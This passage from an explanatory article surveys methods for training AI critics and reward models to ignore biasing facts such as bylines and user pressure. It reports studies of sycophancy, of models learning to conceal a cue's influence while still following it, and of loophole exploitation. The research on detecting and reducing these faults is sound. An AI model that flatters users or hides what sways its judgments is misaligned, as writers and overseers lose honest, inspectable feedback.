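Staged disclosure works for facts that a program can withhold, such as a story's revision history, but not for the physicist's clumsy English, which is in every sentence of the argument the critic has to read. A critic may also need a fact for one part of its task even though that fact could bias another part. If a user says "I wrote this", the critic should soften its tone but not change its score. A developer can split scoring and commenting between two critics, but in a live conversation about a draft, one model usually does both.

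Instructions to ignore a fact are unreliable, so the remaining option is training, in which the developer adjusts the model itself until it produces the desired outputs. The training data can be ordinary works with ratings or counterfactual pairs made for the purpose.

### Patterns in ordinary data

Ordinary data contains only one version of each work, so it can't show directly how a critic would have scored the other version. Veitch and colleagues worked out the pattern an invariant critic's outputs must follow in such data, and found that it depends on how the ratings arose.

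A text can lead to a rating, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, or it can follow from one, as when a film reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. Readers' scores for stories are like the shoppers' votes, because people read a story before they score it.

In the table, X is the text, f(X) is the critic's output, Y is the rating in the data and Z is the fact to ignore. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

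| How the ratings arose | What an invariant critic must show |
|---|---|
| The rating leads to the text | f(X) ⊥ Z, given Y |
| The text leads to the rating, and a common cause may link Z with the rating | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The text leads to the rating, and only the selection of the data links Z with the rating | f(X) ⊥ Z, given Y |

(The last row also assumes that, once Z is known, only the parts of the text that Z doesn't affect help to predict the rating.)

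Suppose a model reads film reviews and predicts whether the reviewer liked the film, and Z is the genre. In the data, reviewers liked 70 of 100 comedies and 30 of 100 horror films. An accurate model will give more favourable outputs for comedies overall, but its outputs should be independent of genre among the films that reviewers liked, and also among the films they didn't like.

The opposite can hold for the shoppers' votes. Suppose book buyers write more cheerful reviews than shoe buyers and also vote "helpful" more freely. If a cheerful review and a gloomy one have the same number of votes, the cheerful one probably had more generous voters and is less helpful than the gloomy one. A critic that ignores cheerfulness should then score the cheerful review lower on average. Here the critic's scores should be independent of cheerfulness across all reviews, but not among reviews with equal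 votes.

To train a critic, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the right pattern:

training loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The number λ controls how much the penalty counts. If Z has two values, the penalty for the pattern f(X) ⊥ Z is

D[f(X) when Z = 0, f(X) when Z = 1]

where D is a distance between two distributions of outputs, and is 0 if they are identical. (The researchers used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy.) For the pattern that holds given Y, the program computes this distance separately for each rating and adds the results:

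D[f(X) when Z = 0 and Y = 0, f(X) when Z = 1 and Y = 0] + D[f(X) when Z = 0 and Y = 1, f(X) when Z = 1 and Y = 1]

The wrong penalty makes a model discard useful information. If a developer used the simpler penalty on the film reviews, the model would have to give both genres the same share of favourable outputs. At 50%, it would misjudge at least 20 comedies and 20 horror films, and no other share would reduce the total. The penalty that compares films with equal ratings would let the model judge every film correctly.

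The researchers tested this on Amazon clothing reviews with BERT, an early language model. In one test, the model predicted star ratings, and Z was an artificial mark on common words such as "the". With the matching penalty, changing the mark flipped 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the wrong penalty. In another test, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the fact it was supposed to ignore.

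A critic can satisfy the matching penalty without being invariant, because the penalty compares groups of outputs instead of two versions of one work. Suppose half of all stories deserve a 3 and half a 4, and a famous name turns every 3 into a 4 and every 4 into a 3. The distribution of scores is the same with and without the name, although the name changed every score. A critic that gives every work the same score also satisfies the penalty. When the researchers made the penalty too strong in a task about pairs of sentences, their model gave the same answer for every pair.

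The method also assumes that the parts of the text that Z doesn't affect are unrelated to Z in the data. This assumption fails for authors' names because talented people tend both to become famous and to write better stories. The penalty may then push the critic to remove a gap in average scores that reflects a real difference in quality.

### Learning from the clean prompt

Counterfactual pairs avoid these problems because the developer can require the same output for both versions of one work. In consistency training, a model learns to answer a prompt that contains a biasing cue as it would answer the same prompt without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this.

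One method trains the model's outputs. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers then add a remark such as "I like answer A" to the question and train the model to give its original answer anyway. The other method trains the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. This training reduces the squared difference between the activations for the prompts with and without the remark, over the text at the end that both prompts share.

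The researchers then tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user.

| Model and training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, outputs | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, activations | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 86.0% | 90.3% |
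| Gemini 2.5 Flash, outputs | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Both methods helped Gemma considerably, but Gemini had less room to improve and lost a little accuracy. The model should supply its own clean answers, because answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, made Gemini worse on both measures (last row).

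Consistency training assumes that the model's clean answers are good, so it would be poorly suited to a critic that already praises everything. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to models deliberately given various faults. Training usually reduced some faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task, but it made sycophancy worse more often than better. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy.

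Training on whole answers can also teach a model to hide a cue's influence. The clean answer never mentions the cue, so the model learns not to mention the cue even when it still follows it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found this in two models. A writer would then lose a useful warning, such as a comment that openly defers to the writer's own opinion of the ending.

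Their alternative rewards only the final choice. Suppose that a critic picks the author's favourite of two endings in 40% of readings when it knows the favourite, and in 5% when it doesn't. Each reading with the cue earns a reward of

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

where T is 1 if the critic picked the favourite and 0 if it didn't. Picking the favourite earns −0.21 and picking the other ending earns 0.14, so the two rates move together, while the critic stays free to mention the cue. On types of cue that the training hadn't included, this worked as well as output training for one model and better for the other. It also largely preserved how often the models mentioned the cue. It needed only 64 questions instead of about 2,000, but the researchers had to sample 128 answers to each version of every question.

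This method doesn't need a clean prompt, because it can pull the rates for several versions towards their average. A developer could rewrite the physicist's paper in several kinds of English and train the critic towards the average verdict. This idea extrapolates from multiple-choice questions, and it would still be hard to change the English without changing the argument.

### Correct cues lose influence too

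Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four consistency methods on the same 1,213 questions. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much. This is unsurprising because a model can satisfy all four methods by ignoring suggestions, and 80% of the suggestions in training were wrong. The researchers also tried training targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct, but these mostly weakened the effect on wrong and correct suggestions alike.

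A critic can safely learn to ignore an author's name or a filename, because neither should affect its feedback, whatever it suggests. But a critic that learns to ignore the author's replies may also ignore a good explanation.

The position of the cue also mattered. Every suggestion in training came before the question. When the researchers put the suggestion at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow it. Varying the position in training helped with suggestions at the end, though for one model it halved the benefit for those at the start. A critic that has learned to ignore a byline above a story may still react to a biography below it.

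### Pairs that teach a critic what matters

A developer can also use pairs to teach a critic what it should respond to. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues did this for reward models in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). They started from UltraFeedback, a collection of questions with pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash list the qualities that mattered for each question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model learned to prefer the better version.

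To teach it what to ignore, the researchers paired two answers with an unrelated question and labelled them a tie. If neither answer addresses the question, the longer or better formatted one deserves no extra credit. With Δ as the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), the training losses are

- −log σ(Δ) when one answer is better, where Δ is its score minus the other's
- −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] for a tie

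The loss for a tie is smallest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, a model built on Gemma 2 9B was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method that also added artificial pairs. The new model also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text. But a version that scored each answer separately was right on only 65.8% of difficult chat questions, compared with 69.2% for the earlier method.

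The tie pairs contributed to this, since every version with ties did better than one that used only pairs in which one answer was better. For fiction, a developer could have two stories scored against a brief that neither follows, but the hard part would be writing the list of qualities. If the model that writes the list treats a likeable narrator as essential to a good story, the critic will learn to do the same.

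Newer methods work on the model's internal representation of a text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that separates the factors that should affect the score from those that shouldn't, such as length, and filters out the latter.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

An author who disputes a criticism may be applying pressure, offering evidence or both. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned a right answer when pressed without evidence and how often they corrected a wrong one when shown evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the trained model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often. Training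 models both to resist pressure and to correct mistakes when shown evidence solved the problem on that set, but not on every set or for every model.

In real conversations, it is hard to separate a user's insistence from evidence, because a user who disagrees may know something the model doesn't. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) therefore uses a test in which the right response is known exactly. The model chooses between two possibilities that start out equally likely. It receives evidence of stated strength, and then a user of stated reliability disagrees.

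Suppose the evidence favours A over B by 3 to 1, so the probability of A is 75%. If a user who is right 90% of the time says B, the odds become 3 × 1 to 1 × 9, or 1 to 3, and the model should switch to B. If the same answer comes from a user who is right only half the time, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the model should keep A.

Without help, Qwen2.5-7B changed 77% of its answers under bare pressure. It changed its answer almost as often when the disagreeing user was no better than chance (54%) as when the user was an expert (60%).

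The remedy runs the model twice. First, the model reads a version of the prompt with all the evidence but without the pressure, and the program records its activations in four late layers, where the model settles on its answer. Then the model reads the full prompt, and the program pulls the activations in those layers towards the recorded ones. The table shows how often the model kept its answer under pressure and how often it changed its answer when the evidence required it.

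| Method | Resisted pressure | Updated on evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.88 | 300 |
| Pushing activations in one fixed direction | 0.53 | 0.57 | 40 |
| Training only to resist | 1.00 | 0.01 | 125 |
| Two passes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Single pass | 0.73 | 0.97 | 50 |

The model trained only to resist had learned never to change its answer, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only sycophancy.

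The perfect two-pass result is less useful than it looks because someone has to write a version of the prompt without the pressure, and a developer who has that version can send it to a fresh critic and use the answer. Yang and Yeung therefore present the result as an upper limit on what is possible, though it does show that the models had the information to do both things at once. The single-pass version, which uses a small trained component instead of the pressure-free prompt, is closer to what a critic would need in a live conversation, but the pressure still swayed its answers about a quarter of the time.

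The two-pass method also worked on ordinary multiple-choice questions. It stopped three models from giving in to pressure, which they had done 58% to 90% of the time. It also made them more likely to accept a reliable correction. Qwen, for example, did so in 84% of cases instead of 62%. In a check using activations recorded from a different question, resistance fell to between 0.33 and 0.38, so the content of the first pass mattered, not just the disturbance. All the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

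Two other training methods try to teach the model this judgement. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes training in which each cue points to the right answer half the time, so the model gains nothing on average by following or opposing it. In Yang and Yeung's follow-up, *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), the training data states how reliable each source is, and the model learns to change its answer when the source is more reliable than its own first estimate. The trained model followed the stated reliability even when the source's prestige suggested the opposite.

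An author's reply includes no such figure. If the author says the narrator is lying in the first scene, the critic has to look for signs of the lie in the text, and none of these experiments trained a model to do that.

### What to report after training

A developer should measure invariance on new works, sensitivity to real faults, and performance on cues that weren't part of the training. These invented results are for a critic trained to ignore a byline above a story:

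| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shift from a byline above the story | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Absolute shift from a byline below the story | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Absolute shift from "I wrote this" | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Drop in score when the ending is ruined | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Criticisms withdrawn after bare insistence | 60% | 20% |
| Criticisms withdrawn after a sound explanation | 80% | 35% |

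Only the top row suggests that the training succeeded. The other rows show that the critic learned little about ignoring other cues, now responds half as strongly to a ruined ending, and has become more resistant to changing its judgments.

Gupta and colleagues recommend testing correct and wrong cues on the same questions, and stating whether "held-out" means new questions or new types of cue. A control model trained the same way but without the cue is also worthwhile. For one of their models, the control achieved two-thirds of the improvement on the trained cue, so most of the benefit came from further training on the model's own answers rather than from the pairs.

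The measurements also go out of date when a model is trained further. After a short round of ordinary training on unrelated instructions, all of the researchers' models followed cues more often, including the original model, which had never had consistency training.
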